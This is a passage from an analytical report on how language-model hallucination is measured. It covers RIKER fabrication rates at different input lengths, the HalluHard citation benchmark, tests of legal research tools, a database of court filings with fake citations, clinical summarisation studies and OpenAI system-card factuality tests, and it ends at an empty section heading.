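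The change of judges also lowered the scores. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which collects scores that developers report, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the first version. On the second version, which uses the same prompts, their scores are 14 and 15 points lower. On average, the three original judges caught only 24% of the unsupported human-rated responses and wrongly flagged 11% of the supported ones. The new judges flag more of both, so much of the fall probably comes from the grading.

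### RIKER and questions that have no answer

Writing the answer key before the documents can avoid the judge problem. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, introduced RIKER, a benchmark that does this. Software fills a database with facts about invented people, properties and companies, then uses templates to turn those facts into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, without a language model. Because the database contains every fact in the documents, a program can score the answers by fixed rules.

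Some questions ask for a fact in a single document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Others require the model to combine documents, for example by counting a landlord's leases. A third group asks about people or companies that appear nowhere in the collection, or about details missing from one of its documents, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The collection has no answer to these questions, so the correct response is "unknown" or "not applicable".

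Roig reports three measures related to hallucination. Grounding is accuracy on the single-document questions. Fabrication is the error rate on the questions with no answer. Faithfulness is accuracy on both groups together. It excludes the questions that combine documents, because a wrong count may be an arithmetic error rather than a hallucination.

Faithfulness can hide a high fabrication rate. The first study had about five single-document questions for each question with no answer, so

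$$\text{faithfulness}\approx\frac{5\times\text{grounding}+(1-\text{fabrication})}{6}.$$

With 128,000 tokens of documents, DeepSeek-V3 fabricated much more often than GLM-4.5-Air (30.4% against 17.9%), but its faithfulness score was slightly higher (85.3% against 84.1%) because it found more of the facts that were in the documents.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), a larger study, shows that models that are equally good at finding facts in documents can differ widely in how often they fabricate answers. On collections of 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly at their best settings. But when the documents didn't contain the answer, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated one for 3.4% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B for 49.5%. A test that only asked about facts in the documents would have missed this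 difference.

The best of the 35 models in the larger study fabricated answers 1.2% of the time at that length, and the median model about 25%. How much this matters depends on how often users ask about things that aren't in the documents. If one question in twenty has no answer there, a model with a 25% fabrication rate will invent answers to 1.25% of all questions. If half the questions have no answer, as might happen when someone searches a set of contracts for an unusual clause, it will invent answers to 12.5%.

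### The effect of longer input

In the first RIKER study, the fabrication rate of the open-weight model GLM-4.6 rose from 10.2% with 32,000 tokens of documents to 22.9% with 128,000 and 78.6% with 200,000. The 10.2% figure is weak evidence because it comes from about 11 questions, each asked eight times. Qwen3-Next-80B's rate fell from 40.9% to 15.2% between the shortest and longest collections, which Roig attributes to the small number of questions in the short test.

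The larger study supports that explanation. With more questions, Qwen3-Next's rate started low and rose slightly, while GLM 4.6's still rose steeply. Roig reports these fabrication rates for five of the eleven models that he tested at all three lengths:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.6% |
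| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.7% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 17.6% | 10.5% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 71.6% |

All eleven models fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, even with each model at its best setting for each length, and none had a fabrication rate below 10% at 200,000. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 models but fell for 7.

A test has to use inputs as long as those in the planned product, because fabrication rates on shorter inputs may not predict rates on longer ones. GLM 4.7 fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, so a tester who stopped at 128,000 might have wrongly concluded that it handled long input well. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next had the same rate at 32,000 tokens but different rates at 200,000.

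Vectara also finds that hallucination rates generally rise with article length. But in its test, a longer article allows a longer summary, which could explain the rise. RIKER's answers to these questions are usually a single name or number, so longer answers can't explain its results. However, its longer collections also contain more documents (637 in the first study's largest collection, versus 110 in the smallest). A model may fabricate more because there are more similar leases to confuse, in which case a single long document might not have the same effect.

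Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, usually made much less difference. Roig found that a temperature above zero gave less fabrication in 53% of the combinations of model, length and hardware he tested, although many developers set it to zero in the hope of more factual answers. With long input, a temperature of zero also made models more likely to repeat themselves until they hit the output limit.

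RIKER's figures come from open-weight models, so they don't cover GPT, Claude or Gemini. The test documents are tidy, invented and in English, and real files with scanning errors or contradictions could produce different rates. RIKER also puts the whole document collection in the prompt, so its results don't directly apply to a system that first retrieves a few passages.

### Do models that do well from memory also keep to documents?

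Cheng and colleagues tested the same 15 models on grounded and closed-book tasks in FACTS, so the results can be compared directly. The closed-book part has 2,104 questions that five open-weight models all got wrong, although the answers are in Wikipedia. The last column of the table shows the share of responses that were neither correct nor abstentions. Ranks are out of 15, with 1 the best.

| Model | Grounding score | Closed-book correct | Closed-book wrong |
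|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% (1) | 63% (2) | 35% (6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% (2) | 31% (9) | 64% (13) |
| GPT-5 | 70% (3) | 56% (5) | 31% (3) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69% (4) | 76% (1) | 22% (2) |
| GPT-5 mini | 58% (7) | 16% (14) | 16% (1) |
| o3 | 36% (14) | 57% (4) | 41% (9) |
| o4-mini | 29% (15) | 20% (12) | 69% (14) |

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between grounding and closed-book accuracy is 0.28, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. It rises to about 0.43 if the models are ranked by fewest wrong closed-book answers instead of by accuracy. With 15 models, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.52 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so neither figure establishes a relationship. A moderate relationship is still possible, particularly since errors by the grounding judges could obscure it.

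For someone choosing a model, the exceptions matter more than the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks near the top for keeping to documents but gets most closed-book questions wrong, while o3 does well from memory but poorly with documents. A good AA-Omniscience score is therefore a poor reason to choose a model for summarising contracts.

Rankings can differ even between tests based on supplied documents. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are among the top four on FACTS Grounding, but both had hallucination rates above 10% on Vectara's leaderboard, and Gemini 3 Pro was not in its top 25. FACTS penalises responses that contain too little to be useful, while Vectara's summarisation test favours short, cautious summaries.

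### Reasoning modes

Several reasoning models had high hallucination rates in the summarisation test. Reasoning may make models more likely to add a conclusion that the passage doesn't state, which the prompt forbids. But these models also differ from the low-scoring ones in size, training and perhaps summary length, so reasoning may not be the cause.

The FACTS results don't show a consistent effect of reasoning on grounding. Reasoning models are at both ends of the grounding ranking, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 near the top and o3 and o4-mini at the bottom. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, is in between at 45.6%.

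Neither benchmark's published results compare the same model with reasoning on and off, so they can't show whether reasoning raises or lowers the rate of unsupported statements. That comparison would be easy to run on the 7,700 summarisation articles, which are enough to give a good chance of detecting a change from 10% to 12%. Comparing summary lengths would help to show whether any increase came from longer summaries.

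## Professional questions in law and medicine

A lawyer or doctor who asks a model for advice often doesn't have the relevant document, so the model has to find sources, cite them and describe them accurately, sometimes over several rounds of questions. It can therefore make both kinds of error covered so far, by inventing something from memory or by misreporting a real source.

### HalluHard

The benchmark HalluHard, released in 2026, has 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and coding. Each question starts a three-turn conversation. After each of the first two answers, another language model writes a natural follow-up question based on the conversation so far. Except on coding questions, the model being tested must put a citation next to each factual claim.

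HalluHard distinguishes two ways a cited claim can fail. A reference failure is a citation to a source that doesn't exist or whose details don't match a real one, such as an appeal court decision on notice periods that the model invented. A content-grounding failure is a claim that the cited source doesn't support, such as a claim about notice periods that cites a real decision about unpaid rent.

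To limit costs, HalluHard uses 100 opening questions in each of the three subjects that require citations. It samples five claims from each response, for at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. One language model extracts the cited claims, and another searches the web, opens the sources (including PDFs) and checks them. A legal citation fails if the year or page number is wrong, even if a reader could still find the case easily. A description also fails if the source supports only part of it. A statement by the model that it needs to check a source counts as an abstention, not a hallucination.

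For coding, the checker reads the whole response and fails it if any installation step, import or function call is invented. Looking up each function call separately would flag some valid ones, because a response may define a function in one place and use it in another. The coding figures are therefore rates per response, while the others are rates per claim.

The table shows the results for some of the 17 configurations tested.

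| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
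| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search has the lowest average across the four subjects, at 30.2%, followed by GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search at 38.2%. These averages mix the two units. Without coding, the averages are 30.6% and 45.7%, so the gap nearly doubles.

A claim-level rate of 30% is very high for professional work. If errors were independent, a response with five claims would have an 83% chance of containing at least one error. But the questions are deliberately hard and the checker is strict, so ordinary legal or medical questions would probably produce lower rates. The checker's mistakes could also inflate the figure a little. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, it would measure a true rate of 25% as 30%.

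All the models in the test came out between August and December 2025, and newer generations have since replaced them. Larger and newer models did better. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2, all with little or no reasoning. Current models would probably have lower rates, so the patterns are more useful now than the percentages.

### What web search fixes

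Web search removes most invented sources but a smaller share of misdescribed ones. On the research questions, it cut reference failures (invented sources) from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Content-grounding failures (misdescribed sources) fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus.

About half of GPT-5.2's claims lack support in the papers cited for them, but someone who checks only that each paper exists would find little wrong.

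Part of the problem was that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the checker could open but the models could not open from their search results. The same model might do much better in a product with a better document reader. Claude also cited more encyclopaedia-style pages and GPT more research papers, which the designers think explains much of the gap between them. An encyclopaedia entry is easier to describe correctly, but a doctor may still want the original trial.

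Search helped less with the legal questions. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell by 12 points, while GPT-5.2's rose by 2. That rise is smaller than the 95% margin of error, which is between 2.4 and 9 points, depending on how strongly errors cluster within the 100 conversations.

### Later turns, reasoning and obscure facts

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. HalluHard suggests that models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each new response takes the whole conversation as input. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn came up again later. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest rate, repeating 34 of 166.

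Most wrong references did not reappear, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. A model may build on an earlier mistake without citing the same source again. The follow-up questions may also be harder, because they ask for more detail about a point the model has already covered. A fairer test of the designers' explanation would correct the first answer in half the conversations and then ask the same follow-up in all of them.

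Coding showed the opposite trend. Conversations began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing a particular function, which left the model less room to make things up. A product's error rate over a long conversation may therefore depend on whether its users tend to broaden or narrow their requests.

HalluHard also compares the same model with reasoning on and off, which the summarisation tests did not do. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning and 28.8%, 33.5% and 25.7% at low, medium and high effort. Reasoning lowered the rate at all three settings, but the rate did not fall steadily as effort increased. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at all three effort settings. On medical guidelines, GPT-5.2 did no better with reasoning at its default setting than without it.

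More reasoning effort also led the models to cite more sources. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different authorities in the sampled legal claims, compared with 920 at high effort. If the number of claims in a response grows faster than the error rate falls, the reader gets more wrong claims in total. HalluHard does not measure that total because it samples at most five claims per response.

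In a side experiment with 350 short questions, the designers compared invented research papers and artworks with real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to abstain when the item was invented. The designers suggest that an obscure paper, unlike an invented one, leaves a few traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. If this also holds in law, asking a model about a made-up case is a poor test of whether it will describe a little-known real one correctly.

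### Commercial legal research tools

Law firms can buy tools that search a legal database and pass the results to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani, et al., 2024), a study by researchers at Stanford and Yale, tested three of these tools: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their plan before they collected the results.

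They wrote 202 questions of four kinds. Some were general research questions, such as those on a bar exam. Others depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and others were about simple facts of a case. The rest contained a false premise. One of these was why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, when she was actually in the majority.

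Magesh and Surani count a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect or cites a source that doesn't support the claim. A refusal counts as incomplete, and so does a correct answer without a supporting citation. A response counts as accurate only if it is correct and properly supported.

| System | Accurate | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 17% |
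| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| GPT-4, without a legal database | 49% | 43% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same hallucination rate, 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions. Among complete responses, the rate is about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. A lawyer who gets a complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI therefore has much less reason to trust it than the 17% rate suggests.

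With 202 questions, the 95% confidence intervals are about ±5 points for the two lower rates and ±6 to 7 points for the others. The difference between Westlaw and Lexis+ AI is well outside sampling error, but Westlaw's advantage over GPT-4 is only just outside it.

The vendors had made much stronger claims. Casetext, a legal technology company that Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had advertised RAG as "eliminating" hallucinations, and Thomson Reuters said its method avoided them. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. That promise could be narrowly true if every citation leads to a real case, even when the tool misstates what the court decided. HalluHard would classify such an answer as a content-grounding failure, the type of error that most often remains when a model uses search.

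The Stanford team tested these products in the first half of 2024, and vendors have since had more than two years to change the models, databases and instructions behind them. The figures are still cited as if they were current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the 17–33% range in the present tense, though it also cites a 2026 federal appeals case, *United States v. Farris*, to support its statement that RAG tools hallucinate. The range remains good evidence that adding a legal database doesn't eliminate hallucinations, but it doesn't estimate the rate for any product on sale today.

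In HalluHard's newer legal results, Claude Opus 4.5 with search has a hallucination rate of 33.0%, which matches Westlaw's rate only by coincidence. HalluHard counts claims from general-purpose models that search the open web, while the Stanford figures count whole responses from tools that search a curated database.

### Court filings with invented citations

Some of these errors reach judges. The scholar Damien Charlotin maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of legal decisions in cases where generative AI produced hallucinated content, usually fake citations. It had 87 cases on 18 May 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025). eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported 149 on 9 June and 690 on 16 December. The total had reached 1,545 by 4 June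 2026, according to the blog post *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

New entries therefore arrived at about 2.8 a day in the second half of 2025 and 5 a day in the following six months. More lawyers and people representing themselves may have been using AI, and judges and opposing lawyers may have become better at spotting hallucinations, so the increase does not show that models were hallucinating more often.

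eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because it would also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument is weaker than it looks. Courts rarely go back to check the citations in a closed case, so better detection would mostly add new cases. The database alone can't separate more use from better detection.

A hallucination rate also needs a denominator, and nobody knows how many court filings lawyers and litigants write with AI. The database gained 855 cases between mid-December 2025 and early June 2026. That would be less than 0.1% of AI-assisted filings if people filed a million of them in that time, and 1.7% if they filed 50,000.

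The numerator is uncertain too. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that many state trial court decisions never enter searchable databases, so the list misses cases. The list may also overcount, because Charlotin includes some decisions in which a party's use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. One case can also contain many fake citations.

Even a complete list would not measure a model's hallucination rate, because it would omit the fake citations that lawyers catch before filing. An error enters the database only if the person who should have checked the model's work fails to catch it. The list also probably includes too few misdescribed cases relative to invented ones, because an opponent can show in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but needs an argument to show that a brief misreads a real one.

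Some professionals in many countries have filed AI output without checking it, despite wide publicity about the problem. Courts have responded with rules about checking. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules, under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Checking that a citation is accurate is harder than checking that the case exists, because it requires reading the case.

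### Clinical notes and summaries

One of the most common tasks in medicine is turning a consultation or a long record into a short note. Clinicians can usually compare the note with its source line by line. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarisation, cites a review by Bednarczyk and colleagues of 30 such studies, in which hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only two of the studies tested a system on data from an outside institution or population, and only one analysed the risks to patients.

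The lowest figure in that range matches the result of Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*. Several of them worked for Tortus, which develops note-writing software. Their language-model system wrote 450 notes from transcripts of consultations, and clinicians labelled every sentence. A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. The clinicians graded an error as major if it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

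| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two percentages in the second row have different denominators, so they understate how much more common omissions were than hallucinations. On average, each note had about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and nearly 4 omissions. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were still more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

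The 1.47% rate is per sentence. If each hallucinated sentence were in a different note, 42% of notes would contain one. The true share is probably lower because errors cluster, but a doctor who signs twenty notes a day should still expect to see hallucinations regularly.

Asgari and colleagues tested 18 configurations of their system, varying the prompts and the steps it followed. They report that these refinements brought major errors below the rates earlier studies had found in notes written by people. This is encouraging, but those studies used different consultations and graders. The samples were also small. The average configuration produced 25 notes, with about 5 major hallucinations and 16 major omissions in total, so a fall from 5 to 2, or even from 16 to 8, could easily be chance. Choosing the best of 18 configurations also favours ones that did well by chance, so a developer should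 test the chosen one again on new consultations.

A direct comparison with doctors gave a less favourable result. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a 2024 study, clinicians rated summaries written by a model and by physicians for patients moving from the emergency department to a hospital ward. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's summaries averaged 4.52 for correctness and 4.06 for patient safety, compared with 4.90 and 4.50 for the physicians'. The average completeness scores were closer, at 4.00 and 4.16, but 8% of the ratings gave the model's summaries only 2 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 2% for the physicians'.

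There is less evidence on other clinical uses. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, a review of 11 studies, found that only two had measured hallucinations or errors. In one, GPT-4 invented 3 scores on a standard memory test and the older open-weight model LLaMA-2 invented 27. The other found no fabricated answers to 60 questions from carers. By the first section's rule for error-free trials, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

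The review also cites evidence that models write detailed responses to fabricated clinical information in up to 82% of cases. This seems to conflict with HalluHard, where models often abstained on invented items. Different prompts may explain the discrepancy. HalluHard's questions are directly about the invented item, while a false detail in a patient's file can be one line among many true ones, and the question is about something else.

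### Severity and omissions

A hallucination rate counts all errors equally. In a note about a sore throat, a wrong date for the last appointment counts as much as an invented penicillin allergy. A system can therefore lower its rate and become more dangerous. Suppose one system makes 200 errors in 10,000 claims, 10 of them serious, and a second makes 100 errors in the same number of claims, 50 of them serious. The second has half the hallucination rate but makes five times as many serious errors.

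A one-word error can be serious in a summary of a report on thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from a blocked artery. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, hallucination rates were between 23% and 25%. About 45% of the hallucinations put the vessel on the wrong side, and another 31% named the wrong vessel as the one reopened. One model described a successful procedure as unsuccessful. Such errors are easy to miss because the rest of the sentence is usually right.

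The severity of an error depends on how the output is used as well as what it says. An incorrect memory score could change the recorded stage of a patient's dementia if a doctor relies on it for diagnosis, but in a research database it might only slightly distort an average. The Alzheimer's review similarly notes that misinformation is riskier for a cognitively impaired patient or an exhausted carer than for someone who knows enough to question it. A severity scale written for one use therefore needs revising before anyone applies it to another.

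Tests need to count omissions separately because a developer can usually reduce hallucinations by making the model write less. The thrombectomy study suggests giving each generated statement a confidence score and suppressing those below a threshold. This would remove some false statements, but it would also remove true ones with low scores, and leaving out a real complication can harm a patient as much as inventing one. A test can show whether the threshold helped only if it counts both false statements and omissions.

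Omissions are also harder to find. A reviewer can check a claim in the note by looking for it in the record. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the record and decide what the note should have included. That takes longer and involves more judgement, since two doctors may reasonably disagree about whether a remark about poor sleep belongs in a note about back pain. Graders should agree on what counts as an omission before they see the notes, or the omission rate will partly depend on which doctor did the grading.

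### From a model to a product

Developers who build a product on a model add instructions, a search system, templates and sometimes other models, each of which can change the hallucination rate. On HalluHard's medical questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a rate of 74.0% without web search and 48.8% with it, so calling either figure the rate for GPT-5.2 would be misleading.

*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports a similar comparison for advice on treating acute stroke. The researchers tested six language models, alone and in a framework that divides the work among several agents. On average, the framework reduced the hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%. Since omissions also fell, the framework did not reduce hallucinations simply by saying less. The average safety score rose less sharply, from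 3.70 to 4.01, and a hallucination rate of 20.6% is still high for emergency treatment.

A product can also do worse than the model it uses. A search system may retrieve an overruled case, or a template with a box for "allergies" may lead the model to fill it in when nobody mentioned any. In a product that writes notes from recordings, speech recognition may turn "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty". A test that starts from a perfect transcript will miss this error, and a grader has to check the note against the recording to catch it, because the note will match the faulty transcript.

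A vendor can also replace a product's underlying model, rewrite its instructions or add documents to its database without changing the product's name or interface. A hospital or law firm that relies on a published test should therefore ask which version the testers used and what has changed since. It should also repeat at least part of the test on its own cases after each major update.

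## Factual-error tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run before release

The questions in HalluHard and SimpleQA are deliberately hard, so error rates on them are a poor guide to everyday use. A company with a popular chatbot can instead test a new model on the kinds of questions its users already ask. OpenAI does this and publishes some of the results in its system cards.

### The GPT-5 test on ChatGPT conversations

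The main test in the GPT-5 card has four steps:

1. OpenAI collects prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations.
2. The model answers them with web browsing on.
3. A second language model, also with web access, extracts the factual claims from each answer and identifies major and minor errors.
4. OpenAI calculates the share of claims that contain any error, and the share of responses that contain at least one major error.

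OpenAI compared the fast model, gpt-5-main, with GPT-4o and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, with o3.

| Comparison | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main against GPT-4o | 26% lower | 44% lower |
| gpt-5-thinking against o3 | 65% lower | 78% lower |

These are relative changes. A rate that is 65% lower could have fallen from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

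In both comparisons, the response-level rate fell by a larger percentage than the claim-level rate. A uniform improvement can't explain this, because if responses kept the same number of claims and errors were independent, the response-level rate would fall by at most the same percentage. Major errors may have fallen faster than minor ones, or the newer models may have made fewer claims per response.

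### What 75% agreement shows about the grader

To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted. The people and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did. This is plausible, because checking claims is tedious and a model can run many searches.

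But an agreement rate means little without the number of claims each side flagged, which OpenAI does not give in its account of the validation. If the grader and the people had each flagged 15% of claims at random, they would still have agreed about 75% of the time. If each had flagged 40% at random, they would have agreed only 52% of the time, and 75% would be well above chance.

The grader and the human reviewers disagreed on 25% of claims. If the grader flagged at least as many claims as the reviewers did, as OpenAI's account suggests, it must have flagged at least 12.5% of all claims. The rate for later models on ordinary prompts is far lower, around 1%. A grader's accuracy on a sample with many errors may not carry over to answers where errors are rare.

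The validation also can't show how many errors the grader misses, because people judged only the claims it had extracted. If the model and the grader both browse the web, they may also rely on the same mistaken page, and a person checking the claim could easily do the same.

The relative changes are more trustworthy than the absolute rates if the grader is equally accurate on both models' answers. Its false alarms then make an improvement look smaller than it is, as in the first section's example. But Fiedler found graders whose accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the answer.

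### Long answers about people, places and concepts

A second test in the GPT-5 card uses prompts from two public benchmarks, so outsiders can run it too. A language model wrote the LongFact questions, which call for detailed answers about specific things or broad concepts. The FActScore prompts are requests for biographies of notable people.

OpenAI's o3 grades each response in two stages. It first lists every factual claim in the response that is relevant to the prompt. OpenAI then divides the claims into batches of ten and gives each batch to a separate copy of o3, along with the prompt and response. That copy searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure. OpenAI reports claim-level error rates and includes the exact grading prompts in the card's appendix.

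OpenAI runs the test on each model once with browsing and once without. This separates what a model learned in training from what it can look up, which the test on ChatGPT conversations does not do. In both settings, gpt-5-thinking made one-fifth as many factual errors as o3.

o3 graded its own answers as well as those of its successor, GPT-5, which could bias the comparison. If o3 tends to overlook its own mistakes, its measured error rate was too low, and the true gap between the models is larger than the reported one. The bias would favour GPT-5 only if o3 overlooked GPT-5's mistakes even more often.

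A claim-level rate also doesn't measure completeness, so a two-sentence biography with no errors gets a perfect score. Notable people have many web pages about them, so the results are less informative about questions on obscure people.

### GPT-5.2 on ordinary prompts

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), released with GPT-5.2 that December, repeats the test on representative ChatGPT prompts. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. The news site Aigazine reports these rates from the card:

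| Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine describes this as a cut of roughly 30 to 40%. That is about right for major errors compared with GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Compared with GPT-5, the share of responses with a major error fell by about a fifth, which is closer to OpenAI's cautious description.

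The two columns also show how much the error rate depends on whether claims or responses are counted. Fewer than one claim in a hundred contained an error, but about one response in seventeen contained a major one. For both figures to be right, the average response must contain at least seven claims, and more if some errors are minor or several occur in the same response.

The grader flagged only 0.8% of claims, so false alarms can inflate the error rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. Missed errors are a larger source of uncertainty. If the grader caught only half of the errors, the true rate could be 1.6%.

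OpenAI also used a language model to select prompts in five areas: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was below 1% in all five. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search had a claim-level hallucination rate of 35.6%.

HalluHard's questions are harder, and its checker also fails claims for faulty citations. OpenAI's grader looks for factual errors in answers to ChatGPT users' questions, which may often have been simple. A law firm's questions probably fall between the two in difficulty, so neither figure would be a safe estimate of the rate its lawyers would see.

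### Prompts chosen because models fail on them

As models improve, a test on ordinary prompts finds fewer errors, so comparing two models takes more prompts. OpenAI's later system cards rely on harder prompts. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on anonymised conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination and do not represent ordinary traffic.

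According to the GPT-5.5 card, the model's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. If the first figure is literal, at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead mean that the share of incorrect claims fell by 23%.

OpenAI says the two figures differ because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. On the second reading, about a quarter more claims would be enough to explain the difference, and the average response would contain nearly as many wrong claims as before.

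It isn't clear that GPT-5.5 is more reliable than GPT-5.4 on claims both models would make. An answer with ten claims, one of them wrong, has an error rate of 10%. Adding three safe, true claims lowers the rate to 7.7%, a 23% reduction, without correcting the error. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the average number of wrong claims per response, or by comparing the models on claims that both made.

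Tests on flagged conversations may also favour new models. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT 5.5* that testing on an older model's known failures should in theory give any new model a small edge. Suppose two models each fail on 100 out of 1,000 prompts, with 40 of those failures in common. If users flag the old model's 100 failures and it repeats them all in the test, the new model will fail on only 40 and appear to make 60% fewer errors, even though the two are equally accurate overall. The edge shrinks if the old model's mistakes were partly random, because it will get some of the prompts right on a second attempt.

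OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) partly checks for this bias by adding two other sets of prompts. One represents ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, and the other contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions, where a wrong answer could do serious harm. GPT-5.5 Instant improved significantly over GPT-5.3 Instant on all three sets, most of all on the high-stakes questions.

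OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT, uses the same three sets. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on each. Selecting past failures can't explain the drop on the fact-heavy set, so most of that improvement is probably real. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the high-stakes questions but only by about 30% on the other two sets, which is another reason to test the planned use separately.

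For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI returned to testing only on conversations in which users had flagged an error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes measuring whether the response contains any error and whether it repeats the one the user flagged. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest at very low reasoning settings, which matters for products that need quick answers.

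The second measure is useful for checking whether a known mistake has gone away. It is weaker evidence of general accuracy, because a model that replaces each old error with a new one would get a perfect score.

Flagged conversations are also the only hallucination test listed in two October cards, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI therefore reports much less about these models' error rates in ordinary use than it did for GPT-5.2. The closest substitute is a set of forecasts from replayed conversations, which the next section covers.

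The evidence on GPT-6.2, released in November, is even weaker. Developers who tried the new models complained of more hallucinations, according to a Chinese press report, 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Such complaints are a reason to run a test, but they can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate because the total number of responses is unknown. People who are disappointed with a model are also more likely to post about it.

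### Comparing results from different cards

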